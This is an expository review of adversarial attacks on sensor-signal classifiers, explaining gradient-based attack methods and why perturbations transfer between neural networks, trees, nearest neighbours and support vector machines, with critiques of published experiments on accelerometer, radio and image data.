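# How different classifiers respond to adversarial sensor signals

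## Sensor signals, classifier families and adversarial examples

A sensor signal is a series of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as the acceleration of a wrist or the voltage at an electrode on the scalp. A classifier is a program that assigns a signal to one of a fixed set of categories ("walking", "sitting") after training on signals whose categories are known. An attacker can make many kinds of classifier assign the wrong category by adding a small, deliberately computed change to the input. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. An adversarial example computed on one classifier often causes errors in another, even one that works quite differently. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens with sensor signals and whether some kinds of classifier are more resistant than others, and these experiments share a set of methods and measures.

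### From a waveform to a label

For the public UCI dataset, thirty people wore a smartphone at the waist while performing six activities, and the phone's accelerometer recorded acceleration along three axes 50 times a second. In *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2024) used windows of 128 samples, or 2.56 seconds. With three values per sample, each window holds 384 numbers. They rescaled the data to the range −1 to 1.

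A classifier can label a window in two ways. In the older approach, an engineer chooses summary quantities, called features, and a program computes them from the window and passes them to the classifier. Sah and Ghasemzadeh computed 45 statistical features of a kind common in activity recognition and gave the classifier only those. Accuracy on held-out windows was 72.93% for a decision tree, 76.38% for a support vector machine, 82.05% for a small neural network and 84.85% for a random forest.

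The other route feeds the raw window straight into a convolutional network, which learns its own features during training. The same two researchers built a network whose first layer has 100 filters. Each filter is a template ten samples long (a fifth of a second) that slides along the window two samples at a time and gives a large output wherever the signal resembles it. A second layer applies 50 filters of length five to the output of the first. A pooling step then keeps only each of these filters' largest response across the window, leaving 50 numbers. Two more layers turn these numbers into one score per activity, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive values that sum to one. The activity with the highest value becomes the label.

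By convention, researchers train older methods on features and neural networks on raw signals, but not always. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification*, Usama, Asim and colleagues (2019) trained nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, trees and a neural network on raw radio signals of 256 numbers each.

### How each family reaches a decision

A model family is a group of classifiers that make decisions in the same way. The simplest is logistic regression. For each class, it multiplies every input by a learned weight and adds up the products, then converts the totals into probabilities. Increasing a given input always moves a class's total in the same direction, whatever the values of the other inputs.

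A linear support vector machine also computes a weighted sum, but its training places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the closest training examples. With more than two classes, a common method is to train one boundary per class against all the rest and choose the class with the highest score. Many versions allow curved boundaries by replacing the weighted sum of inputs with a weighted sum of similarities, measured by a "kernel" function, between the input and certain stored training examples.

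The k-nearest-neighbours method stores the training set and has no training phase in the usual sense. To classify a new input, it finds the k closest stored examples and returns their most common label. The value of k varies between studies. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used 1 in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, and Usama and colleagues used 15.

A decision tree is a chain of threshold tests, each on one input. For example, if the standard deviation of the vertical acceleration exceeds a learned value, the window goes down the right branch, otherwise down the left, until it reaches a leaf, which gives its label. Single trees are unstable, so practitioners usually combine many. A random forest combines trees trained on different random portions of the data, in effect by majority vote; Sah and Ghasemzadeh used 100 trees. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting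 errors left by the earlier ones.

Neural networks stack such operations in layers. In a dense network, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below and passes it through a non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A unit in a convolutional layer covers only a short stretch of the signal, and the layer applies the same weights at every position. A recurrent network processes the samples in order, combining each one with its state, a set of numbers carried over from the previous step. It computes the label from the final state or from all the states together.

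Usama and colleagues call a classifier conventional if it is not a deep network. Many writers call such classifiers "classical", but in work involving quantum computing that word can mean "not quantum", which includes deep networks. Wu, Adermann and colleagues (2023), in *Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning*, use it this way when they compare a classical convolutional network with a quantum classifier, whose trainable parameters are the rotation angles of gates in a quantum circuit.

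### Computing an adversarial example

An adversarial example x′ = x + δ adds a perturbation δ to the original input x. The attacker looks for a δ that changes the classifier's label and has a size of at most ε, the perturbation budget.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why a small δ can be enough. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of d inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the shifts add up and the score rises by εmd. Each input changes by only ε, but the total effect grows with the length of the signal. Random noise of size ε has a smaller effect because its shifts mostly cancel. With random signs and weights of similar magnitude, the score typically changes by about εm√d, which for a window of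 384 numbers is about twenty times smaller than the change the attacker achieves.

For a neural network, the gradient takes over the part that the weights play in the linear case. Let J(x, y) be the loss, a number that training drives down and that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each input, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of the full permitted size:

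x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

For two-class logistic regression, this is exactly the worst perturbation within the budget. In their 2014 experiment, a logistic regression classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The attack raised that to 99%, with ε = 0.25 and pixels scaled from 0 to 1. A deep network is only approximately linear near x, so a single long step may overshoot or miss.

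The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵢ, y))), with x₀ = x

Here "clip" moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted band. Sah and Ghasemzadeh used 50 steps of ε/50. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. It projects each step back into the allowed set of perturbations and usually starts at a random point inside that set. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) reserves the name PGD for the version with a random start, whereas Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it for the multi-step attack in general. They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses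 were close together. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better perturbations. Their conjecture concerns neural networks and does not apply to models without gradients.

More steps make an attack stronger on the model that supplied the gradients, but they can make it weaker on others. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attribute this to overfitting to the source model, the one on which the attacker computes the perturbation. Their remedy is to accumulate gradients over the steps:

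gᵢ₊₁ = μgᵢ + ∇ₓJ(xᵢ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xᵢ, y)‖₁

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + α · sign(gᵢ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier direction the attack keeps, and μ = 0 gives the plain iterated attack. In 2017 tests on photographs, 72.3% of FGSM's adversarial images fooled the source network and 28.2% fooled a second network. Plain iteration raised the source figure to 100% but lowered the second to 22.8%. Adding momentum kept the source figure at 100% and raised the second to 48.8%. A low transfer figure may therefore depend as much on the attack as on the model attacked.

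The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and maximising the damage, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the wrong label t and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it. In its most common form the attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxⱼ≠ₜ Z(x′)ⱼ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Z(x′)ⱼ is the network's score for class j before softmax. With κ = 0, f is positive while any other class outscores t and zero once t draws level or leads. A search over the constant c balances keeping the perturbation small against making the attack succeed. With a larger κ, t must lead by a wider margin, which requires a larger perturbation. The published form assumes inputs between 0 and 1 and writes x + δ as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always stays in that range. For data scaled from −1 to 1, tanh(w) alone would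 keep the values in range. The other attacks need an explicit step to do this. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes how attackers clip values that fall outside the valid input range.

### Models without a gradient

All these formulas require a score that changes smoothly with the input, which a decision tree does not have. Its thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and its output is constant inside each box. The gradient is therefore zero inside a box and undefined at a threshold where the output jumps. The same holds for a vote among trees. A nearest-neighbour classifier also divides the space into regions of constant label, and the label changes only where a different set of stored examples becomes the closest.

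Without a gradient, an attacker loses a convenient method of search, but the decision boundary may still lie very close to the input. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues found other ways to reach it. For nearest neighbours, they replaced the hard choice of the closest example with a weighted average over all stored examples, with weights that fall smoothly with distance, and applied FGSM to this smoothed copy. For a decision tree, their algorithm starts at the leaf that the input reaches, looks for a nearby leaf with a different label, and changes only the features tested on the path between the two. It does not look for the smallest such change, which exact attacks on trees find using more computation.

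Support vector machines are a borderline case. Papernot and colleagues list them as non-differentiable because the label is the sign of a score. But the score of a linear machine does have a gradient, which is its weight vector, and their attack moves the input a chosen distance in the opposite direction.

### What the attacker knows, seeks and alters

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely and computes the perturbation on it directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker knows only a source model completely, computes the perturbation on that model, and sends the result to a target model, hoping it works there too. The attacker does not need the target's training data. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues trained a source model on the answers that a classifier hosted by Amazon gave to 800 queries. The hosted classifier then mislabelled 96.19% of the adversarial digit images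 they sent it, at ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. For targeted attacks, FGSM and its relatives use the loss for the desired label and reverse the sign of the step, so that each step lowers that loss. Targeted success is harder to achieve but easier to interpret, because the classifier must mistake the perturbed window for a specific activity. An untargeted attack may succeed just by disordering the signal in the window. Sah and Ghasemzadeh used "sitting" as the desired label throughout.

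Attacks on sensor data can perturb either the signal or the features computed from it, a distinction that seldom arises in image research. A signal-domain perturbation alters the recorded waveform. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, using FGSM and BIM to move the value at each time step up or down. A feature-space perturbation alters the numbers computed from the waveform, and the altered numbers may not match any possible waveform. For example, if the features include the mean and the maximum of a window, FGSM can raise the mean above the maximum. Sah and Ghasemzadeh perturbed features when they compared six classifiers, because the conventional classifiers took features as input. To carry out such a perturbation, an attacker would have to change the data inside the device after the features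 are computed, or find a real movement that produces the altered features. Success rates in feature space therefore measure how sensitive the classifiers are, but they are weaker evidence about what someone could do to a sensor.

### Measuring size and success

Carlini and Wagner define the three commonly used measures of perturbation size. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, and it is the measure that FGSM, BIM and PGD normally limit. L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of squared changes. L0 is the number of values changed, regardless of amount. The saliency map attack, which alters a few influential inputs one after another, uses L0.

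A value of ε means little without the scaling of the data. On data scaled from −1 to 1, ε = 0.5 is a quarter of the range, and the same perturbation would have ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the recorded accelerations ran from −2 g to 2 g, a quarter of the range would be 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity. On standardised data, ε = 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation, and its share of the range depends on how many standard deviations the data span.

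Radio engineers more often state the power of the signal relative to that of the perturbation, in decibels:

signal-to-perturbation ratio = 10 · log₁₀(signal power / perturbation power)

Power goes with the square of amplitude. At 20 dB the perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's power and 10% of its amplitude; at 25 dB it has about 5.6% of the amplitude. The two ways of stating size can be compared. A waveform confined between −1 and 1 has a root-mean-square amplitude of at most 1. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.5 has an amplitude of 0.5 at every sample, unless clipping reduces it, so the ratio is at most about 6 dB. By the standards of radio that is an enormous disturbance. (The ratio is also distinct from the signal-to-noise ratio in descriptions of radio datasets, which concerns noise that was in the recording before any attack.)

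Attack success needs to be defined just as carefully. The UCI decision tree has an accuracy of 72.93%, so it mislabels about 27% of windows without any attack, and counting every wrong label as a success would include those errors. Sah and Ghasemzadeh avoid this by leaving out inputs that the target misclassified without a perturbation. Other papers, including that of Usama and colleagues, report accuracy before and after the attack, so readers have to work out the share of correct answers lost. For example, if a forest falls from 85% to 40% and a tree from 73% to 35%, the forest loses more percentage points, but both lose slightly over half of their correct answers.

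### What a fair comparison needs

The perturbation budget must be equal for all the models, under one measure and one scaling, which can be hard to arrange. In the 2016 comparison by Papernot and colleagues, the perturbations computed on most models had an average size of 11.5%, measured by the sum of absolute changes. The attack on the decision tree had no setting to match this and produced perturbations of 1.05%. If few of the tree's adversarial examples fooled other models, the roughly elevenfold difference in size would be enough to explain it. The Carlini-Wagner attack is also hard to match because it has no fixed ε. Sah and Ghasemzadeh list it with the other attacks under four budgets, and in their untargeted test with the UCI data as source, its success rate on the source network is 100% under all four.

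A study has to report clean accuracy alongside each success rate, as well as the results of a control with random noise of equal size. For FGSM, the natural control adds ε or −ε at random to every value. If random noise changes one classifier's labels almost as often as the attack does, that classifier tolerates little disturbance of any kind, which is a different finding from susceptibility to an attacker. Usama and colleagues cite earlier work on radio in which FGSM did more harm than Gaussian noise, but many comparisons between classifier families omit the random-noise control.

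Each classifier family should also be tested with an attack that suits it, because a weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, a method of training networks to resist adversarial examples, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the attacks Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2016 succeeded against distilled networks every time. The robustness of a tree or nearest-neighbour classifier is similarly in doubt if it was tested only with perturbations computed from another model's gradient. This is common in experiments on sensor signals, where researchers attack a neural network and then test the conventional classifiers on the resulting examples. The success rate for the network then comes from a white-box attack and the other rates come from transfer, so a lower rate for the tree is expected even if a direct attack on it would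 succeed just as often.

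## Why a perturbation computed on one model can fool another

### Two linear classifiers

Take two linear classifiers trained for the same task, a source model with weights w and a target model with weights v. Each chooses the correct class if its score, the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, is positive. The most damaging perturbation for the source within the budget ε is the one FGSM computes, δ = −ε sign(w). It changes the two scores as follows:

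source: −ε Σ |wᵢ|

target: −ε Σ vᵢ sign(wᵢ)

The perturbation lowers the target's score by ε|vᵢ| at each input where w and v have the same sign, and raises it by ε|vᵢ| where the signs differ. The score falls overall if the inputs with matching signs account for more than half of the target's total absolute weight.

Suppose two linear models take the same 128 inputs, every weight in both has size 0.1, and 70% of the signs agree. A perturbation that shifts each input by ε to lower the source's score reduces that score by 128 × 0.1 × ε = 12.8ε. In the target, the inputs whose signs agree lower the score by 8.96ε and the others raise it by 3.84ε, a net fall of 5.12ε. A perturbation with random signs would leave the target's score unchanged on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √128 × ε, or about 1.13ε. The transferred perturbation is less than half as effective as on the source, but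 it has about 4.5 times the typical effect of noise of the same size.

If both scores start at 1, the source model changes its label once ε exceeds 0.078 and the target model once ε exceeds 0.195. The attack would therefore show no transfer at a budget of ε = 0.1 and complete transfer at ε = 0.2.

The length of the signal also matters. When a share p of the signs agree and all weights are equal in size, the transferred perturbation has (2p − 1)√d times the typical effect of random noise, where d is the number of values in the signal. For an accelerometer window of 384 numbers, 60% agreement makes the perturbation almost four times as effective as typical random noise.

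When the weights differ in size, the target's score falls by R · ε Σ|vᵢ|, where R lies between −1 and 1 and measures how well the source's signs match the target's weights. Σ|vᵢ| is the most that an attacker with full knowledge of the target could lower its score per unit of ε. A target can therefore resist a transferred perturbation because R is small, because its score changes little under any attack, or because its score was high to begin with. We cannot tell which of these is responsible from a low transfer rate alone.

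Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial examples transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates this with two logistic regression models trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s. Their weights were similar, so their adversarial examples should be similar too.

Equal accuracy does not guarantee similar weights, though. Suppose every example of one class is (1, 1) and every example of the other is (−1, −1). A classifier with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (0, 1) both make no errors, yet lowering the first input fools only the first classifier. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) give a similar case in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, but they also prove that some direction always fools both. That direction is the weight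 vector w₀ of the support vector machine with the widest margin, which in this example points along (1, 1).

The proof uses the fact that the vector w₀ is a weighted sum of training examples, Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 or −1 according to the class, no αᵢ is negative, and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Let u and b be the weights and constant of any other linear classifier that labels the whole training set correctly. Then u · w₀ = Σ αᵢyᵢ(u · xᵢ + b). Each yᵢ(u · xᵢ + b) is positive because the classifier labels xᵢ correctly, so u · w₀ is positive. Moving an example of the positive class against w₀ therefore lowers its score under every such classifier, and moving it far enough changes the label. Charles and colleagues extend the result to classifiers trained on separate samples from one population, where with high probability a single direction works for most of the training examples. But the theorem does not limit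 how far the attacker must move, and an attacker who follows the source model's gradient might not move along w₀.

### Trees and nearest neighbours as targets

A decision tree responds to a change in an input only if the change carries the value across a threshold that the tree tests, so small changes do not add up across inputs. Suppose a tree treats a value above 0.30 at one input as evidence for "walking", and the linear model used to compute the attack gives that input a positive weight for "walking". With ε = 0.1, the attack lowers a value of 0.35 to 0.25, which sends the window down the other branch. But it lowers a value of 0.55 only to 0.45, so the window stays on the same branch, however large the linear model's weight is.

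A tree of depth ten tests at most ten inputs per window, so most of the perturbation has no effect on it. But the attacker does not need to know which inputs the tree tests, since FGSM moves every input by the full budget. If each of the ten tests independently had a 10% chance of changing its outcome, at least one would change for 65% of windows. The new branch may still end in a leaf with the old label, and a random forest's prediction changes only if enough trees change their votes.

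For nearest neighbours, the set of closest stored examples has to change. Let a be the closest stored example of the correct class and b one of another class. The perturbed input x + δ is closer to b than to a when

2δ · (b − a) > ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²

Between these two stored examples, the method behaves as a linear classifier with weights b − a, so the earlier argument about signs applies. A perturbation transfers well if it points from stored examples of the correct class towards nearby examples of another. If it moves x away from all of them equally, their order by distance stays the same and so does the prediction. With k = 15, the perturbation has to change enough of the fifteen nearest neighbours to change their most common label.

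### The 2016 comparison on handwritten digits

The experiments that test these explanations used images, mostly of handwritten digits, and not sensor signals. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used the MNIST digits, which are 784-pixel images with values from 0 to 1. They first measured transfer between models of the same family, training five models in each of five families on separate sets of 10,000 images. They tuned each attack until it fooled the model it was computed on almost every time. Adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models at rates above 94% and between convolutional networks at rates of at least 49%. Support vector machines, trees and nearest neighbours showed less transfer within the family.

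The linear account fits the result for logistic regression. Its training problem has a single best solution, so different samples of digits lead to similar weights. In a decision tree, by contrast, a new sample can change the first threshold and therefore every split below it. Papernot and colleagues suggest that wide margins help the support vector machines, and that trees and nearest neighbours may be robust because they have no gradient.

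To measure transfer between families, Papernot and colleagues trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training images and tested the adversarial examples computed on each model against every model. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples computed on logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. Across all sources, the tree was the easiest target, with rates from 47.20% to 89.29%. The convolutional network was the hardest, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%, and the researchers also count nearest neighbours among the resistant families. Logistic regression was a better source than the network against every family except networks themselves. A majority vote of the five models, which gives protection only if its members fail on different inputs, misclassified up to 44.14% of the examples, with the highest rate on those computed on logistic regression.

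These figures are not enough to determine which families are robust. The network's range includes examples computed on the network itself, so even the direct attack succeeded at most 38.27% of the time. That attack was a single FGSM step with ε = 0.25, and a stronger one might have fooled the network more often and transferred differently. The tree results lack a random-noise control. Changing every pixel by a quarter of the full range could push many values across a threshold, whatever the direction of the change. The tree's high rates therefore show that it tolerates such changes badly, but not how much of the damage came from what the attacker learned on the source model.

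Transfer may not always require similar models. In the same work, Papernot and colleagues trained networks to imitate each of the other classifiers by querying them for labels. In the version of the method that used the fewest queries, the imitation agreed with a nearest-neighbour classifier on 82.46% of test images but with a decision tree on only 48.62%. Yet trees were the easiest family to fool. An attacker can apparently fool a tree without a good copy of its decision rule, provided the perturbation crosses the right thresholds.

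Similarity did help against the classifier hosted by Amazon. After 800 queries, a logistic regression source reached 96.19%, while a neural network source reached only 87.44%. Papernot and colleagues later found in Amazon's documentation that the hosted model was itself a logistic regression. After 6,400 queries the network source reached 96.78%, so the difference in family no longer mattered once the source imitated the hosted model closely enough.

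### Shared features in the data

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that models learn similar weights because of regularities in their training data. Some of these regularities predict the label well but are so faint that a small perturbation can remove or reverse them. Training rewards a classifier for using any regularity that predicts the label, however faint, so different models trained on the same task come to depend on some of the same faint ones.

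Suppose that walking produces a large swing in acceleration and also a ripple of amplitude 0.02, caused by the phone shaking in its holder. Both reliably distinguish walking from sitting. With ε = 0.05, an attacker cannot hide the swing but can cancel or invert the ripple. This puts every classifier that relies on the ripple at risk, whether it is a network or a tree. The perturbation hardly changes the size of the swing, so a classifier that uses only that feature is not at risk. On this account, a model family resists transfer to the extent that it uses different features from the source model, whether or not it has a gradient. Sah and Ghasemzadeh have tested the idea on accelerometer data.

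In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) report geometric evidence that fits this view. They estimated how many independent directions lead from an input to an adversarial example, and found that the adversarial examples span a connected space of about 25 dimensions. Two such spaces are more likely to intersect if they have more dimensions, and the researchers found that two different models had a significant fraction of the space in common. This would explain why transfer is frequent but incomplete, since an attack may change the input in a direction that works on both models or in one that works only on the source model. The overlap does not show why the models share these directions, and similar decision boundaries could produce it without any particular set of fragile features.

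Chance differences in training can also keep a perturbation from transferring. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, point out that where training examples are sparse, the data hardly constrain a neural network's decision boundary, so its position there depends on the network's random initial weights. A perturbation that moves an input into such a region may fool the source model but not a network of the same design that started from different weights.

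### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Transfer depends on more than how alike two models are, because swapping the source and target can change the result, even with linear classifiers. Suppose model A has weights (1, 0.1, 0.1) and model B has weights (1, −1, −1). An attack computed on B lowers A's score by 0.8ε. An attack computed on A subtracts ε from all three inputs, which raises B's score by ε and makes B more confident. The results differ because the sign step ignores the size of the source's weights, while the change in the target's score depends on the size of the target's weights.

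Charles and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between networks and linear classifiers. Their proof covers two-layer networks whose output weights are never negative. In such a network, the inputs labelled −1 form a convex region, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The direction from a training example labelled −1 to one labelled +1 leads out of this region. If a convex region contained an endless path in some direction from one of its points, it would contain the parallel path from all of them, so this direction must eventually lead out of the region from every point. The same direction also changes a linear classifier's label, because a linear classifier splits the space into two convex halves. The argument does not work in reverse, and Charles and colleagues construct a dataset on which the best direction against linear classifiers does not fool a network,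 because it never leaves the network's curved region.

A 2018 experiment tested whether perturbations computed on one model fool another, using 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each trained on 10,000 random digits. The attack took 40 gradient steps, with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.40. The experiment also tested random perturbations of the same size, a control that Papernot and colleagues had left out. The support vector machines lost the most accuracy on examples computed on other support vector machines. Examples computed on networks reduced their accuracy less, but still far more than noise did. The networks were vulnerable to examples computed on other networks, but examples computed on support vector machines fooled them only slightly more often than noise did.

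Charles and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer more readily to classifiers with simpler boundaries. The low transfer rates on the convolutional network in the 2016 results are consistent with this. An experiment that attacks a neural network and tests the resulting examples on conventional classifiers therefore transfers them in the favourable direction when those classifiers are linear. Swapping the two models could produce a much lower transfer rate.

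### One network against a hundred forests

Results from random forests seem to support the same conclusion, with an even larger difference. Katzir and Elovici trained a convolutional network on MNIST, picked 1,000 test images and computed 100 adversarial examples from each. They then trained 100 more networks that differed from the first only in their random starting weights, as well as 100 random forests. On average, an adversarial example fooled 8% of the new networks and 74% of the forests.

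The network figure in this comparison, 0.08, is for untargeted transfer, and the forest figure almost certainly is too. The paper describes the comparison as targeted, which would require source and target to give the same wrong label, but in its first experiment the mean for those same 100 networks was 0.08 for untargeted transfer and 0.02 for targeted. The paper counts untargeted transfer as successful when the perturbation changes the target's label for an image, so an image that a forest already misclassified counts only if its label changes.

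The two means do not show that forests are nine times as vulnerable as networks. The attack moves along the source's decision boundary and stops very close to it, so each example only just fools the source. Another network whose boundary lies a little further out will still give the correct label. Attacks that go well past the boundary, such as FGSM with a large ε, are more likely to fool the other network too. The network figure also depends heavily on the task. When Katzir and Elovici repeated the experiment with larger networks and the CIFAR-10 set of small colour photographs, the mean untargeted share rose to 0.36.

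The forest figure has a different weakness. Background pixels in MNIST are mostly exactly zero, and a tree can place a threshold just above zero to test whether a pixel contains ink. A tiny increase at such a pixel then sends the image down the wrong branch. If that is why the forests failed, random noise of the same size might have fooled many of them too, but Katzir and Elovici did not test this. A recorded waveform rarely stays at one exact value for long, so forests trained on sensor signals may not fail in the same way.

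The experiment also showed that the share of networks an adversarial example fooled only weakly predicted the share of forests it fooled. The correlation was 0.24, so one share accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. (Most examples fooled hardly any networks, and this lack of spread would itself lower the correlation.) The share of networks fooled depended much more on the image than on the perturbation. Its standard deviation was 0.02 between perturbations of one image and 0.18 over the whole set. Two studies that attack different inputs can therefore report different transfer rates for the same pair of models.

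Even the source network's random starting weights affected whether an attack fooled the target. In a test on CIFAR-10, Katzir and Elovici computed matching attacks on two source networks that differed only in those weights. The two attacks gave the same result on 80% of trials, but in most of these both attacks had failed. Agreement fell to 27% after leaving out the examples that fooled no target.

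From this they conclude that transfer poses little threat from an attacker who cannot fail even once, such as someone trying to pass an airport's face recognition system. That is reasonable if the attacker has one attempt and needs a nearly invisible perturbation. The conclusion is weaker if the attacker can try repeatedly or use a larger perturbation, and an attacker can have a high average success rate without knowing which examples will work. One source network is also a small sample for comparing model families.

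### A 2026 test with hand-designed features

If fragile features explain transfer, a pipeline that reduces the input to coarse summaries should filter out some of the perturbation. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026). They computed perturbations on VGG16, a convolutional network, and added them to the photographs. They then reduced each photograph to a histogram of oriented gradients, which records how strongly brightness changes in each of several directions within small cells of the image. Four conventional classifiers received only these features, much as an activity classifier may receive only statistics of a window of sensor data.

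With FGSM at ε = 4/255, the classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their correct answers, depending on the classifier and on how the features were set up. Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features give no inherent protection. Their design makes the losses hard to interpret, however, because they perturbed the same images on which they had trained the classifiers. A classifier does unusually well on images it has already seen. With k = 3, for instance, each training image is one of its own three nearest neighbours. Accuracy on unseen clean images, which they measured by cross-validation when tuning the classifiers, gives a better baseline:

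| Target model | Unseen clean images | Training images, clean | Training images, FGSM 4/255 | Training images, FGSM 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 13.2% |

At the smaller budget, the kernel machine's accuracy falls from 74.3% to 31.0%, but it was right on only 33.4% of unseen clean images. Nearest neighbours and the tree also fall to about their accuracy on unseen images. Much of the drop for these three may come from losing their advantage on images seen in training, which random noise might remove just as well. The linear machine had no such advantage, so its fall from 42.0% to 27.4% is better evidence of transfer. At 8/255, all four fall well below their accuracy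 on unseen images, to between 13% and 18%, where guessing would give 10%. There was no random-noise control at either budget, and each result comes from a single run.

The features also affected which classifier family was most vulnerable. In the set-up shown in the table, the kernel machine lost about 58% of its correct answers at 4/255, the largest share of any family, and the tree lost 41%. When Hsain and colleagues normalised the features over larger blocks of the image, the kernel machine lost 31% and the tree lost 51%. The perturbed photographs were the same in both cases.

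Hsain and colleagues' clearest result is that FGSM did more damage than ten-step PGD in every combination of classifier and features, although PGD was far more effective on the source model, where it reduced accuracy from 98% to about 1%. They present this as a reversal of the usual order, but Dong and colleagues had already found in 2017 that plain iteration could reduce transfer between networks. The same thing happened in the 2026 experiment when the target was a second convolutional network, whose accuracy fell from 90% to about 77% under FGSM but only to about 83% under PGD.

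## Wearable accelerometers: six classifiers and one attacked network

The broadest comparison of model families on accelerometer data comes from Sah and Ghasemzadeh. They computed adversarial examples on a small neural network and tested them on five conventional classifiers trained on the same windows. They then trained pairs of convolutional networks on different people, body positions and datasets to see whether adversarial examples made for one network would also fool the other. The final version dates from 2024, but their 2020 preprint, *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, had already reported most of the same figures.

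### The data and the count

The UCI recordings, made in a laboratory, gave 10,299 windows. The MHEALTH dataset comes from ten volunteers who wore sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. It gave 5,133 windows of twelve activities, though Sah and Ghasemzadeh dropped jumping because it had too few samples. For the third dataset, Daily Log, seven people wore a smartphone and a smartwatch wherever they liked during their ordinary day. It gave 16,434 windows, spread evenly over six activities. The first two datasets had been filtered to remove noise, but Daily Log had not.

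All six classifiers took the same 45 features from each window as input. The source model was a dense network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the nearest-neighbours classifier used k = 5.

The count of successes excludes windows that the target already mislabelled and, for targeted attacks, those it already labelled "sitting". The preprint defines success more loosely, as any wrong label, but reports the same figures. The researchers seem to have applied the stricter rule. Their Carlini-Wagner attack has a success rate of 7.57% on the UCI support vector machine, which mislabels 23.62% of test windows without any attack, so the count must exclude most of those errors.

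### Untargeted attacks

The table shows each classifier's accuracy on unperturbed test windows and the success rate of untargeted BIM attacks at ε = 0.5, both as percentages.

| Target model | UCI accuracy | UCI success | MHEALTH accuracy | MHEALTH success | Daily Log accuracy | Daily Log success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network (source) | 82.05 | 99.81 | 97.19 | 97.04 | 89.82 | 89.41 |
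| Support vector machine | 76.38 | 84.78 | 90.46 | 80.45 | 87.61 | 52.11 |
| Logistic regression | 76.54 | 84.12 | 89.90 | 81.17 | 85.66 | 54.93 |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.10 | 86.33 | 96.07 | 79.73 | 87.90 | 51.67 |
| Decision tree | 72.93 | 85.98 | 92.22 | 84.62 | 85.08 | 79.92 |
| Random forest | 84.85 | 89.79 | 96.39 | 85.58 | 89.87 | 55.29 |

On the UCI data, the attack changed the conventional classifiers' labels for 84% to 90% of windows. Guessing at random among six equally common activities would be wrong 83% of the time. The attack budget is so large that it creates a ceiling effect, and the differences of a few percentage points between classifier families don't show which family resists better.

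The classifiers differed more on Daily Log. Four of the five conventional classifiers changed their label for 52% to 55% of windows, but the decision tree did so for 80%. FGSM was weaker than BIM on the source network but transferred better to all five, as expected if BIM, the iterated attack, overfits to its source. Under FGSM, the tree was again the easiest to fool, at 83%, and nearest neighbours the hardest, at 57%.

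Sah and Ghasemzadeh suspect that everyday recordings contain more noise, so different algorithms learn different rules from them. That would explain the lower transfer, but the attack was also less effective on the source network (89%, compared with almost 100% on the UCI data), so disagreement between models cannot be the whole explanation. Also, ε = 0.5 is not the same disturbance in each dataset, because the rescaling sets −1 and 1 at the most extreme values, and a single outlier can stretch the scale.

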